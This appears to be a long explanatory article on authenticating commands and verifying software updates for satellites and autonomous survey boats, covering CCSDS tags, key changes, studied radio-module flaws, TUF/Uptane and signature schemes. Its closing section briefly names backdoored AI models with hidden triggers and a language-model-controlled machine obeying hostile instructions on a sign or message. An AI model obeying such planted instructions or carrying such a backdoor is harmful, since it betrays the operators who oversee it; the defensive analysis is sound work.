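On average, an attacker would succeed halfway through. But these times assume nonstop transmission, and a satellite in low orbit is within reach for perhaps 28 minutes a day. At that rate, 10 hours of transmission would take three weeks, and six years of transmission would take about 300 years.

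A slow link therefore reduces the risk of using a 32-bit tag, at least for a single satellite. But if a hundred satellites share one key, an attacker with enough transmitters can divide the guesses among the satellites. One correct guess may also be enough, because in one of the modules a single accepted command can switch off the tag check.

CCSDS works out the length the other way round, from the risk that an operator will accept. If an attacker can make *N* guesses and the operator tolerates a probability *p* that one of them succeeds, the tag needs at least

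*t* = log₂(*N* / *p*) bits.

CCSDS sets *N* at 11,059,200 guesses, assuming an attacker sends 64 forged commands a second for 48 hours, the longest CCSDS expects a key to remain in use. It sets *p* to the probability that a satellite would accept a command without detecting that radio noise had damaged it, reasoning that a successful forgery should be no more likely than such an error. The resulting tag length ranges from 78 to 118 bits, depending on how noisy the link is, and CCSDS rounds it up to 128. With a 32-bit tag, the same attacker would have about one chance in 390 of success within the 48 hours.

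A cash machine can use a four-digit code because it keeps the card after a few wrong attempts. CCSDS rejects a similar design for satellites, in which the satellite uses a shorter authentication tag but stops accepting commands after too many failures. An attacker could then send wrong tags on purpose and lock out the owner.

The full-length tag adds very little transmission time. In the CCSDS format, the tag, the counter and a number that identifies the key add 22 bytes to each command. Sending those bytes takes 0.7 milliseconds on the boats' link, and only 18 milliseconds even at 9.6 kbit/s.

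The key should be longer than the tag, since an attacker who records one genuine command can test keys on a fast computer without transmitting anything. CCSDS raised its recommended key length from 128 to 256 bits because a large quantum computer could, in theory, reduce the work of finding a 256-bit key to that of finding a 128-bit one.

### Changing keys from a distance

An operator has to replace keys from time to time, for example when an employee with access to them leaves or when someone may have copied them. The satellite must already hold the right key when a contact begins, because a pass lasts only minutes and the first command in an emergency has to work immediately. Satellite operators therefore avoid the short exchange of messages that web browsers use to agree on a fresh key with each website they visit.

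CCSDS describes three ways to supply a satellite with keys. The operator can load enough keys before launch to last the whole mission. It can load a few master keys and later send new working keys encrypted with them. Or it can send a number, which needn't be secret, that the satellite uses with its master key to compute a new working key. In each case, the operator should confirm that the new key works before deleting the old one.

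The master key is the weak point. Bader observes that an intruder who has copied it can decrypt every working key the operator sends afterwards. Changing the working keys therefore does not shut the intruder out, and the standard's procedures offer no other way to do so. Bader argues that operators should plan for a copied master key, since a satellite may work for more than ten years and somebody will probably attack its ground segment in that time.

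Bader prefers ratcheting, a method that secure messaging apps use, in which each new key depends on the previous key and a fresh secret. In the version Bader sketches for satellites, the control centre encrypts the secret with the satellite's public key. An intruder who copied every key on the ground but has since lost access can't compute the next key, because only the satellite has the private key needed to decrypt the secret.

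This works only if the intruder stays passive for a while. An intruder who is still active could send the next secret first and lock out the owner. Ratcheting can also fail if the satellite and the control centre fall out of sync, because they then no longer share a key. Bader leaves open whether any method can restore the link without giving up the protection. Bader compares the methods on paper, without testing them on a spacecraft, so an operator would need good evidence from trials before relying on ratcheting.

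The survey company has an easier option because it can load new master keys by cable whenever a boat is in harbour. For each boat at sea, it can keep a second master key on a computer with no network connection and use that key only after a break-in.

If machines also sent orders to each other, they would need more keys. A fleet of 200 boats would need 19,900 keys if every pair had its own. As an alternative, CCSDS mentions sharing one key across a whole group of satellites, but then one stolen machine endangers all the others. The company can avoid both problems by sending all orders from land.

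### Why operators leave a way round the protection

CCSDS published its standard in 2015. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it a year later and confirmed in 2023 that it remains current, according to ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2016). Before the standard existed, every mission that wanted protected commands had to design its own system. Satellites take years to build and often work for more than a decade, so Bader doesn't expect many of those now in orbit to use the standard.

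Besides age, another reason is that operators fear locking themselves out. CCSDS lists emergencies in which this could happen. A satellite may be tumbling and unable to report which commands it has accepted, so that the two counters no longer match, or radiation may corrupt the memory that holds the keys. The satellite then rejects genuine commands that it urgently needs. A university with one small satellite may well be more likely to lose it this way than to an attack.

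Some missions therefore include a "clear mode", in which the satellite accepts commands without checking them. CCSDS advises against it, but concedes that operators of a civilian mission may reasonably worry more about a broken command link than a forged command. A command from the ground or an automatic routine on the satellite can switch the mode on.

Attackers could exploit an automatic clear mode. If it starts after, say, two weeks without a valid command, someone who jams the owner's signals for two weeks can make the satellite accept commands from anyone. The attacker would have to transmit during every pass, which gives the authorities many chances to find the transmitter, but a determined state could probably manage it. Planta and colleagues suggest a similar timer that would disable security features in a controlled way after a loss of contact, but it has the same drawback.

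CCSDS's other solution is better for most missions. The satellite keeps a separate recovery channel, with its own keys and counter, that the operator never uses in normal work. These keys sit in memory that neither a power failure nor a mistaken command can erase. If the main channel fails, the operator can still send authenticated commands to repair it. However, nobody can cancel a stolen recovery key, so the copy on the ground needs stronger protection than any other key. The survey company's offline master keys could serve as recovery keys.

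Even a complete implementation of the standard doesn't prevent jamming or hide how often an operator contacts a satellite. It also doesn't protect the messages that manage the resending of lost commands, because the satellite has to process them before it checks any tags. An attacker could forge these messages to interrupt commanding, but CCSDS considers the risk acceptable because the operator can reset the process.

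### Three satellites in 2023

For a long time, manufacturers rarely let outsiders examine their satellites' software, so outsiders could only guess how well real satellites protected themselves. *Space Odyssey* (2023), by Johannes Willbold and five colleagues, was among the first studies to examine such software. The researchers obtained the software of three Earth-observation satellites in low orbit, two small and one medium-sized, through the European Space Agency, several universities and a company. They ran it on simulated hardware and did not attack anything in space.

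Researchers found serious flaws in all three satellites they studied and could take full control of two, according to *Whenever there's a paradigm shift, there are security issues* (Michely, 2023). The satellites lacked protections that every phone has. For example, a phone marks the memory that holds incoming data so that the processor won't run it as code. Without this protection, an attacker can more easily get a message to run as a program. Thorsten Holz, one of the researchers, said the satellites' defences were 20 years behind those of ordinary computers, but that it would not be easy to steer a satellite into another object.

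Ruhr University Bochum's *Satellite security lags decades behind the state of the art* reports on a survey of 19 satellite developers. Many thought nobody could attack their satellites because no public documents described the systems, and only a few said they used encryption or authentication. Keeping a design secret is a poor defence when attackers can buy the same parts.

Three satellites and 19 anonymous developers are too few to estimate how common these problems are. The owners who took part volunteered their software, so they may care more about security than most, in which case the average satellite in 2023 was less secure than these three. The review *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) also concludes that some satellite systems lack adequate authentication and protection against replay, and reports that researchers have found weak safeguards in older emergency-beacon systems.

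Some of the missing protections were left out deliberately. In the doctoral thesis *Security Challenges in Modern Space and Satellite Systems*, Willbold simulated the errors that cosmic radiation causes in a satellite's software. One common protection places a marker value in memory and stops the program if an oversized message overwrites it. This protection made the software less reliable under radiation, and the extra code alone didn't explain the effect. Another protection, which restricts where a program can jump, had no significant effect on reliability. Radiation is therefore a fair reason to hesitate over the first protection but not the second.

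### Three radio modules in 2026

*Space Odyssey* dealt mainly with the computers that carry out a satellite's commands. Three years later, Planta and colleagues examined the radio modules that commands pass through before reaching those computers. They chose only modules that had some feature to keep out unauthorized commands, and assumed that operators had configured it as well as they could. The results therefore show how well the protection works when operators use it.

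| Module | Protection of the radio link | Main weakness | Secure boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GomSpace NanoCom AX100 | 32-bit tag | Accepts replays of orders to the module itself | No |
| Libre Space Foundation SatNOGS-COMMS | Fixed secret attached to each order | One overheard order gives the secret away | Yes |
| Endurosat UHF II | Encryption | Accepts unsigned software from other devices aboard | No |

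SatNOGS-COMMS, an open-source communications module, shows why a system needs more than one kind of protection. It checks commands using what amounts to an unencrypted password, so anyone who intercepts it once can reuse it. But the module has secure boot and accepts only signed updates, so an eavesdropper could send it commands but couldn't install persistent malicious code. Adding a tag computed from the command, a secret key and a counter would prevent forged commands too.

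The study found no way for an outsider to get through the UHF II's encrypted radio link, but any device inside the satellite can give the module new software. This matters most on satellites that carry equipment for several customers, because one customer's hacked instrument could take over the radio that all of them depend on. Malicious software could also read the module's encryption keys, which the module otherwise never reveals. Checking a signature on each update would prevent both the takeover and the theft of the keys.

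The worst flaw, which gave the study its name, affects ground stations that use the AX100. GomSpace sells nearly the same radio for satellites and ground stations, with the same software, so the ground version also answers requests that arrive by radio, as the satellite version does. An attacker near the ground station can imitate a satellite and get the radio to disclose the key that authenticates commands. A ground radio doesn't need to accept commands from a satellite, and no radio should transmit its own keys. Blocking either one would have prevented the attack.

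The researchers also found that none of the three modules clearly separates data it passes on from commands that change its own settings, so a device that can send the data can also send the commands. Two of the modules had test connectors that would let someone with brief access before launch alter the software. SatNOGS-COMMS ignores errors reported by its own cryptographic functions, which is especially risky in orbit, where radiation can cause such errors.

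### How many satellites are exposed

The estimate of at least 28 vulnerable satellites concerns the ground-station flaw. Planta and colleagues searched recordings from SatNOGS, a worldwide network of volunteers' ground stations, for a signal format that only the AX100 is known to use. They found it in 64 active missions but didn't test any satellite in orbit.

They then looked for tags in the status messages that these satellites broadcast. Tags look random, so two 32-bit tags should differ in about 16 bits. If the bytes where a tag would sit barely changed from one message to the next, the researchers concluded there was no tag. Twelve missions sent no tags, and 16 often switched between sending and omitting them. In both cases, the ground station can't require a tag, so it can't reject messages from an attacker who imitates the satellite.

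Counting these 28 missions as 28 vulnerable satellites relies on assumptions about equipment that nobody outside the missions has seen. The researchers assume that the radios run software equivalent to the April 2025 version, that GomSpace didn't supply custom versions, and that the ground stations use GomSpace's own radio.

Planta and colleagues call 28 a lower bound because they left out missions whose messages they couldn't interpret and because the recordings don't cover every satellite. It is a lower bound only if their assumptions hold. Any mission that uses another company's ground radio would have to be removed from the count, and some university teams probably build their own radios. The flaw certainly exists, since the researchers demonstrated it on the equipment, but the number of exposed missions is a reasonable estimate that could be too high or too low.

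GomSpace and Endurosat acknowledged the flaws and said they would address them in their next generation of modules. GomSpace also plans fixes for some current models. The vendors confirmed that some of the flaws also affect other products. The researchers have not published the names of the 28 missions or any working attack code, and are discussing the most critical cases with government bodies.

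A new generation of modules won't help satellites already in orbit, and updating their radios is dangerous because a faulty update can cut the only link the operator could use to fix it. But the worst flaw is in the ground equipment, which a technician can replace or update. The operator should then change the satellite's key, in case somebody has already copied it. The AX100 radio can't decrypt commands addressed to itself, so the operator has to send the new key in an encrypted message to the satellite's main computer, which passes it to the radio.

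Researchers also find flaws in the software that handles radio commands. In August 2025, researchers from the German company VisionSpace reported four in NASA's core Flight System, open-source software that runs on many spacecraft. They found up to seven more, depending on the version, in CryptoLib, an open-source program that implements the CCSDS standard. These counts are a poor guide to which software is safest, because researchers can examine open-source programs far more easily than secret ones. But the CryptoLib flaws show that operators can choose a sound standard and still be vulnerable because of the code that implements it. Operators should ask who has tested that code and how they would install a fix.

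### Orders from a genuine control room

If an intruder takes over the survey company's control room, the company's own equipment will attach correct tags to the intruder's orders, and the boats will obey them. The intruder doesn't have to steal the keys, and longer tags or better encryption won't prevent this.

The company can limit what someone can do with one set of keys. Everyday orders, such as a new course, could require one tag, while orders that change the update server, the keys or the tag check itself could require a second tag, made with another key on a separate computer that a different employee controls. An intruder in the control room could then send the boats the wrong way but couldn't switch off their defences.

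Planta and colleagues recommend a similar check inside the machine. The device that carries out an order should check the tag itself instead of trusting the device that passed the order on. A satellite's thrusters would fire only on an order made specifically for them and valid once or for a short time, so malicious code on another device couldn't move the satellite by pretending to be its main computer. On a boat, the engine controller could apply the same rule to rare orders such as a complete shutdown. The rule wouldn't work for ordinary steering, because the control computer has to adjust the rudder and throttle many times a minute without asking anyone on land.

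The counter can also help expose an intruder. Suppose boat 17 reports that the last order it accepted was number 731, but the control room's records end at 728. Someone else has probably used the right key to send the boat three orders. As with the list of correct hashes, the company should keep those records where an intruder in the control room can't edit them.

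## Verifying software updates before installation

An update needs more checks than a command because a hostile program can keep control of a survey boat for months and ignore the tags and counters on later commands, while a forged command affects the boat only until someone corrects it. Several of these checks take place on land before the company transmits anything.

### One update from start to finish

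Suppose the company has fixed a fault in the boats' control program and called the result version 34. One engineer wrote the change and a second reviewed it. A build server turned the source code, the text that programmers write, into the 40 MB program that each boat's processor runs. The company then tested that program on a boat in harbour.

Next, the company writes a manifest, a short file that lists the program's size, hash and version number, and the model of computer that should run it. The company signs the manifest with its signing key and publishes it with the program. The signature also protects the program, because the manifest contains the program's hash.

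*CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) specifies a compact format for such files, mainly for small connected devices. SUIT stands for Software Updates for Internet of Things, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The format was still a draft in June 2026.

The boat downloads the manifest first, so it can reject an unsuitable update before starting the 21-minute program download. It stops that download at the size listed in the manifest, so an endless file can't fill its storage, and then compares the program's hash with the listed one.

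The boat has two storage slots for its control program. It writes version 34 to the spare slot and leaves the running version alone, so a power cut during the write does no harm. It restarts only when that is safe, for example in open water with no ships nearby.

Secure boot checks the software again when the device starts. Quarkslab describes this process in Starlink's user terminal, the dish that connects a customer to SpaceX's satellites. The first program to run sits in the processor's read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. It starts a chain of programs that ends with the operating system, and each one checks the next before running it. The check before installation catches a bad file early, and secure boot also catches a file that somebody altered later.

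Finally, version 34 must pass a test, perhaps reading every sensor, moving the rudder and contacting land within an hour. If it fails or freezes, a timer restarts the boat with the old version. The boat should raise the lowest version number it will run only after version 34 passes. If it did so earlier, secure boot would reject the old version, leaving the boat with nothing to go back to.

### What a valid signature leaves open

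A signature shows that someone with the key approved a file at some point, but not that the file is current or compatible with the rest of the machine. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) argued that an updater has to verify an update's content, its timeliness, and whether the files on offer belong together. They designed The Update Framework (TUF) to do this even if an attacker has stolen some of the keys. Uptane adapts the same ideas for road vehicles, and its standard suggests that they could also work for autonomous aircraft and medical devices.

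The Update Framework (TUF) divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The table takes its descriptions of the roles from TUF's *Roles and metadata* and its example numbers of signers from Uptane.

| Role | What its file states | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys the other roles use | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | Name, size and hash of each update | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the targets files belong together | 1 of 2 |
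| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | 1 of 2 |

Every one of these files also has a version number and an expiry date.

Suppose version 29 of the control program had a flaw that let outsiders take over the boat. Its signature is still valid, so an attacker on the satellite provider's network could send it to a boat running version 31. The boat can stop this rollback attack by refusing any version lower than its own. TUF applies this rule to its signed files, and Uptane also recommends a release counter for each program. For SUIT, *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (Moran, 2022) includes a sequence number that can only rise.

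The Update Framework's *Security* describes how an attacker can also exploit version counters by publishing a file with an extremely high version number, which makes devices reject every genuine release as old. In Uptane, the owner can recover by replacing the snapshot or timestamp keys. This causes each vehicle to delete its stored snapshot and timestamp files, along with their inflated version numbers.

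**Withheld updates.** An attacker who can't alter an update may still block it, or keep sending the boat last month's signed files so that a known flaw stays unpatched. Samuel and colleagues call this a freeze attack. An expiry date lets the boat notice that its information is old, though no check can make a blocked update arrive. TUF's timestamp file is small and expires soon, so the company has to sign a new one often. SUIT's information model also has an expiry time.

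Expiry dates also block some attacks that the version counter allows. If the boat runs version 31 and the newest is 34, an attacker could offer version 32, which has a known flaw. The counter would allow it because 32 is higher than 31, but the boat would still reject it if the signed files that listed version 32 had expired.

A subtler attacker slows the download instead of blocking it. At 1 kbit/s, the control program would take almost four days to arrive, and the transfer would appear to be working at both ends. Uptane therefore requires vehicles to monitor the download speed. The survey company would have to set a low speed threshold for its alarm, because storms can also slow a satellite link.

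An attacker could endanger a boat by making it run genuine files that don't work together. For example, version 34 of the control program might read sonar depths as metres while the old sonar firmware still reports feet, and the boat could run aground. TUF's snapshot file prevents an attacker from combining lists that the company published at different times, but it doesn't force the boat to install everything on the list. Uptane warns that an attacker may let part of a set of updates through and block the rest. The boat can avoid installing a partial set by downloading and checking all of the files before it installs any of them.

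In Uptane, a server chooses compatible versions using its record of the software on each vehicle. SUIT moves more of the decision to the device, because a manifest can specify which versions must already be installed and which maker and class of device the update is for. This is useful for a machine that is rarely in contact, but the company has to get every manifest right in advance.

In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that signed official software for Fedora, a version of Linux. Around the same time, an attacker got a signing system at Red Hat, another Linux supplier, to sign several malicious packages. Red Hat believed the key was safe inside special hardware, but Samuel and colleagues point out that an updater can't distinguish an attacker who holds the key from one who can get any file signed. Neither supplier had a secure way to cancel its key. Fedora sent out a replacement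 key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have had.

Requiring several signatures makes it much harder for a thief to sign a malicious update, provided the keys are kept separate. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any particular key. If one key is enough to sign an update, the thief has a 5% chance of being able to sign one. If an update needs signatures from three of four keys, the chance falls to 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴, or about 0.05%, a hundred times lower. This assumes that the thefts are independent. If one administrator manages the laptops that hold all four keys, a thief could steal them together.

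Uptane also divides the approval of updates between two servers. The image repository holds the programs, and people sign its targets file with keys that they keep offline. The director repository selects the program each vehicle should install and signs these selections automatically, so its keys must be online. A vehicle installs only programs that both repositories have approved. An intruder who takes over the director can choose among genuine programs but can't add a new one.

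As an exception, very small computers may check only the director's signature. Uptane acknowledges that someone with the director's key and access to the vehicle's internal network could install malicious software on them. The survey company shouldn't use this shortcut for the engine controller.

SUIT specifies the manifest but not the servers. A manifest can carry several signatures, but the device's owner must decide whose signatures are sufficient. A company could use SUIT manifests within a system organized like TUF, which may be the most practical choice for a mixed fleet.

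### An Uptane check on boat 17

Suppose solar-powered boat 17 has been silent for 40 days. After weeks of cloud it switched off its modem, and then its battery ran flat. On 12 April the sun returns and the control computer starts with its clock showing 1 January 2020. The boat runs version 31 of the control program and last verified the time on 3 March.

The wrong clock is a security problem. If a clock is too far ahead, valid files look expired and the machine can't update. If it is too far behind, an attacker can pass off old files as current. The boat could take the time from GPS, but an attacker can falsify GPS signals. Uptane recommends a time server for machines without a secure clock, and the company runs one on land. The check then goes as follows:

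1. The boat sends the director a signed report of the software on each of its computers. It also sends the time server a token, a value that it has never used before.
2. The time server returns the time and the token under its own signature. The boat confirms that the token is the one it sent and that the time is later than 3 March, and sets its clock to 12 April. A recording of an earlier reply would contain the wrong token.
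3. The boat asks the director for a newer root file. It has number 5 and finds number 6, because the company replaced a key in March. It accepts number 6 only if enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones have signed it.
4. The boat fetches the director's timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order. It checks each file's signatures, version number and expiry date. The targets file tells the control computer, which it identifies by serial number, to install version 34.
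5. The boat repeats steps 3 and 4 with the image repository's files.
6. It compares the two targets files. They must agree on the program's size, hash, hardware model and release counter, and the counter must not be lower than the installed one.
7. The boat downloads the program, checks its size and hash, installs it and reports the result to the director.

An attacker could hold back the time server's reply, which contains the correct token, and deliver it days later. The company can prevent this by having the boat reject any reply that takes more than a minute. The boat can time the reply without knowing the date, and even a clock that gains an hour a day measures a minute to within about three seconds.

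All the boat's stored files with short expiry periods expired during the 40 days, but they are still useful. VMware describes a test case in which a TUF client has to use an expired timestamp file from its own storage to verify a new one. Boat 17 does much the same. Its old timestamp file can't show that version 31 is current, but the boat can still use the version number in it to detect anything older.

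The extra checks add little download time, since eight files of 10 kB each would take 2.5 seconds on the boat's link. Brief contact is a bigger problem because some of these files can expire before the program finishes downloading. If the boat has enough power for only five minutes of contact a day, the 40 MB program takes five days, but Uptane's suggested expiry period for the director's timestamp, snapshot and targets files is about one day. The boat should therefore fetch fresh copies of these files at each contact and resume the program download where it stopped, provided that the program's hash hasn't changed.

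Someone who stole the time server's key could set the boat's clock far ahead, making every file look expired, or hold it back, but no earlier than the last verified time. To recover, the company would publish a root file naming a new time key, and the boat would reset its clock and start again.

The boat cannot determine from any of this whether an attack or the weather caused its silence. People on land can judge this better because they can see that boat 17 still reports version 31 while the other 199 have updated.

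### Malicious code that gets in before the signature

Uptane explicitly leaves out attacks on the build system, and Samuel and colleagues assumed that developers' internal processes were secure. If someone adds malicious code to an update before the company signs it, the update will pass every check on boat 17.

This happened to SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Attackers got into its build system and installed a program that replaced one source file just before Orion was built and restored the original afterwards, so a developer who reviewed the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the result and released it in the spring of 2020, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers used it to break into far fewer of them, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The attack did not come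 to light until December. The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

In March 2025, attackers altered changed-files, a small tool that more than 23,000 projects on the software platform GitHub used in their automated builds. The altered tool copied passwords and keys from the build machine into the build's log, which anyone could read if the project was public. Most projects requested the tool by a version label, and the attackers had moved the labels to their altered copy. Projects that specified the hash of a known good copy were generally safe. The survey company should specify such a hash for every outside tool in its build, and should never keep its signing key on the build server.

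A reproducible build would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack. In such a build, the same source code and tools always produce the same program, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ because they include details such as the time of day. Once the company has removed these differences, two people can build version 34 on separate computers and compare hashes. They sign only if the hashes match, so an attacker has to compromise both computers in the same way. The comparison won't detect malicious code that is in the source itself or comes from a tool that both computers use.

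Public logs deal with a different problem, the secret use of a signing key. The company records the hash of every release in a log that anyone can read and that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. Each boat accepts an update only with proof that it is in the log. A thief with the key must then record the malicious release in the log, where anyone can see it, or the boats will reject it.

The proof is short because the log combines its entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up to a single hash that the log's operator signs. To check one entry among a million, the boat needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. But a log only makes misuse visible, so the company has to compare it with the list of real releases, preferably with an automatic alert for any mismatch. A log wouldn't have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because SolarWinds itself would have recorded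 the tampered version as a normal release.

Uptane suggests pairing its checks with in-toto, in which each person or machine signs a record of the step it carried out, so that no release can go out without review and testing. The Aerospace Corporation's *SV-SP-9*, part of a catalogue of threats to spacecraft, says an assessment should test whether the mission can survive the failure of its security controls. For a company with 200 boats and perhaps five programmers, a second build computer is the best place to start. Making the builds match takes some engineering, but after that each release needs only a comparison of two hashes.

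### A checksum in place of a signature

Reaction wheels are small motor-driven wheels that turn a satellite by changing speed. WaterISAC's *CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026) records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on one of them, CubeSpace's CW0057, on 2 July 2026. Anthony Rose had found that the wheel would accept firmware from anyone.

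The wheel checked new firmware only with CRC-32, a 32-bit checksum and not a digital signature (CYSAT *News*), so an attacker could alter the firmware and compute a matching checksum.

CubeSpace considers the practical risk low. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13743* (2026), an attacker needs physical access to the wheel, and a separate start-up program can always reload genuine firmware. The official severity score is 3.3 out of 10. That low score seems fair for a wheel already in orbit, as long as no other device aboard can load firmware into it. An operator should check whether any can, because Planta and colleagues found a satellite radio that accepted unsigned software from neighbouring devices.

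There is more reason for concern before launch, when engineers, couriers and suppliers may all handle the wheel. In *SpyChain*, Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues (2025) argue that off-the-shelf auxiliary parts often get much less scrutiny than a satellite's main flight software, which is protected by strict practices. Someone who tampered with a wheel on the ground might not need access to it again.

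Firmware version 5.0.20 adds secure boot, but it is off by default, like the signature check that nobody had switched on at the Polish wind and solar farms. CubeSpace says customers need to activate secure boot, particularly its fully immutable mode, for full protection, so a satellite builder can buy the corrected wheel and still fly it unprotected. Suppliers have an understandable reason to leave such features off, because a customer who mishandles the keys could ruin an expensive part.

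### Physical attacks on Starlink terminals

Secure boot can also fail when somebody takes the device apart. *Glitched on Earth by humans* describes how Wouters, a researcher at KU Leuven, bypassed the signature check in Starlink's user terminal. Disturbing the terminal's power supply at a precise moment during start-up caused a processor error that let unsigned software run. The attack worked even though SpaceX had added defences against deliberate faults. It succeeded against the program in read-only memory, which an over-the-air update can't rewrite, so a complete fix requires a new chip.

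An update could still make a terminal harder to take over. Hackaday's *Inside Starlink's User Terminal* (2025) reports that SpaceX disabled a debugging connector after a researcher gained full control of a terminal. The article covers a later teardown by Darknavy, the security company whose researchers took over Unitree robots.

SpaceX called Wouters's attack impressive but argued that its effect was limited, because it works only on a terminal that the attacker can open, gives no remote access to other terminals, and doesn't directly affect satellites. SpaceX has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound if its network treats every terminal as possibly hostile, as the company says it does. Each terminal has its own identity, which SpaceX can cancel. Terminals can't contact one another through the control network, and a satellite won't download software made for a terminal.

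Starlink also says secure boot is worthwhile even though a determined owner can defeat it, because an attack over the internet could spread quickly to many terminals, whereas a physical attack requires opening each one and working on it for hours. Secure boot also returns a compromised device to signed software when it restarts, although the attacker can get back in through the same flaw until the owner installs a fix.

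The survey boats are more exposed than a dish on a roof, because a thief could tow one away without anyone noticing for days. The company should assume that the thief can run any software on a stolen boat. It should cancel the boat's keys and accept nothing from it, including its reports of which software it runs.

### Keys that have to last for decades

A survey boat might work for 20 years and a large satellite for 15. The program in read-only memory, and usually the public key it relies on, must resist attack for all that time. Unlike a signature scheme in ordinary software, one fixed in the chip at the factory can't be changed with an update.

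Many existing devices use RSA signatures, which are secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. In 2020 the largest RSA challenge number anyone had factored was 829 bits long. In September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that two larger numbers, 862 and 896 bits long, had been factored with help from Anthropic's AI model.

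Most RSA keys in use have at least 2,048 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit key would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, according to the usual formula for the method behind the earlier records. The new records are therefore no reason to recall a device with a 2,048-bit key, but a device with a 1,024-bit key needs replacing soon. The estimate for 2,048-bit keys would be too high if someone found a better method.

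A large enough quantum computer could forge both RSA signatures and the shorter 64-byte signatures that many newer devices use. Nobody has built one yet, but devices made now may still be in use when somebody does. If a device's signature scheme can't be changed after manufacture, its designers have to choose a quantum-resistant one beforehand. Encryption seems more urgent for devices that can switch schemes, because an attacker can record messages today and decrypt them later, while a forged signature harms only devices that still accept the old scheme. According to CYSAT, satellites face a 2030 deadline for quantum-safe encryption.

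Engineers also have to choose the signature scheme carefully. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a fall from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no machine was at risk, but a chip with HAWK in its read-only memory could not have been fixed.

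The US standards agency, NIST, approved two other quantum-resistant schemes in 2024. ML-DSA relies on a different mathematical problem from HAWK's, so the break doesn't automatically apply to it. Its signatures are at least 2,420 bytes. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, over a hundred times the size of the 64-byte kind. Sending one with every short command would be a nuisance, but it adds only a quarter of a second to a software update on the boats' link, and 6.5 seconds at 9.6 kbit/s.

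SLH-DSA or another hash-based scheme seems the safest choice for the start-up program. A more cautious designer could require two signatures from unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. The chip should also hold several public keys from the start, with a way to disable each one permanently, and the company should store the private keys in different places. For software above that level, the company can send a new scheme as an update signed with the old one. It has to do this before anyone breaks the old scheme, because an attacker who had broken it could sign a fake replacement.

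### When strict checks block a repair

Every check adds a way for a genuine update to fail. Suppose a software fault is draining the batteries of a company's autonomous boats, which have two days of power left. The company has a fix, but one key holder is on a plane, another has lost a key, and the timestamp file expired last night. The boats are then far more likely to lose power than to be attacked with a stolen key. If a company closes down or loses its root keys, its machines may never accept another update.

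People who build such systems share the concern. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular renewal of signed files "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and says this renewal addresses a narrow threat. The threat is broader for the survey company, because an intruder at the satellite provider could withhold updates from all 200 boats. But the company would see from the boats' reports that nothing was being installed, so it could reasonably let the image repository's files remain valid for a month or more, rather than a few days, and accept that a boat would take longer to detect a freeze by itself.

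Requiring several signatures doesn't have to make signing less reliable, as long as there is a spare key. If each key independently has a 5% chance of being unavailable on a given day, a company with a single key can't sign on 5% of days. A company that needs three signatures out of four is unable to sign only when at least two keys are unavailable, which happens on about 1.4% of days. The extra signatures protect against theft, and the spare key lets the company keep signing if one key is lost. If the company needed all four signatures, it would be unable to sign on nearly 19% of days.

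Much of the remaining danger comes from checks that block more than they need to. An expired file should stop a boat from installing software but not from sailing, sending reports or carrying out commands. A failed check also shouldn't prevent the next update attempt, and under Uptane, errors should not leave a device in an unrecoverable state.

The company can still return to older software despite the version counter. If version 34 is faulty and version 33 was sound, it can release version 33's program again as version 35. The boats accept it because the number is higher, and an attacker can't do the same without the keys.

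For emergencies, the company can prepare a small rescue program in advance. It would only keep the boat afloat, hold its position and accept a new update. Each boat would store a copy, and the company could use a separate offline key to order the boat to start it, even if the boat's clock was wrong and its files had expired. The boat would still check the rescue program's signature. Someone who stole the offline key could interrupt surveys but couldn't install code.

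Leaving out the signature check itself is much harder to justify, because an attacker could exploit that exception just as they could a satellite's clear mode. If the company worries that it couldn't sign a fix in time, it should rehearse an urgent release twice a year with one key holder absent and a boat whose clock is wrong. A rehearsal takes a day and is likely to reveal an expired file or a lost key while the boats still have power.

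## Checking AI models sent to machines in the field

The survey company can send a new obstacle-recognition model the same way as version 34 of the control program, with a signed manifest and a test restart. Reviewing the model beforehand is harder. An engineer can read a program's source code and notice a line that shouldn't be there, but the boats' 100 MB model is about 25 million numbers (assuming four bytes each), and nobody can tell by reading them what a boat will do when it meets a fishing net.

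Four things can go wrong. The model file may contain code that runs when the boat opens it. Someone may alter the weights on their way to the boat or in its storage. The company may sign and send a backdoored model, which behaves normally except when a chosen trigger appears in its input. And a machine controlled by a language model may follow hostile instructions on a sign or in a message, even though nobody has changed its software.

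### Models that operators already update from a distance

Most of the published examples are satellites. *LeLaR* (2025) describes an AI controller that turns a small satellite, InnoCube, to face the required direction. The satellite can store several trained networks, each in a file of about 105 kB, and the ground team switches between them by command. At 9.6 kbit/s, such a file takes about 90 seconds to send, so short passes would not protect this satellite from a hostile upload. An attacker who could forge commands might also disturb the satellite without uploading anything, by switching it to a badly trained network already on board.

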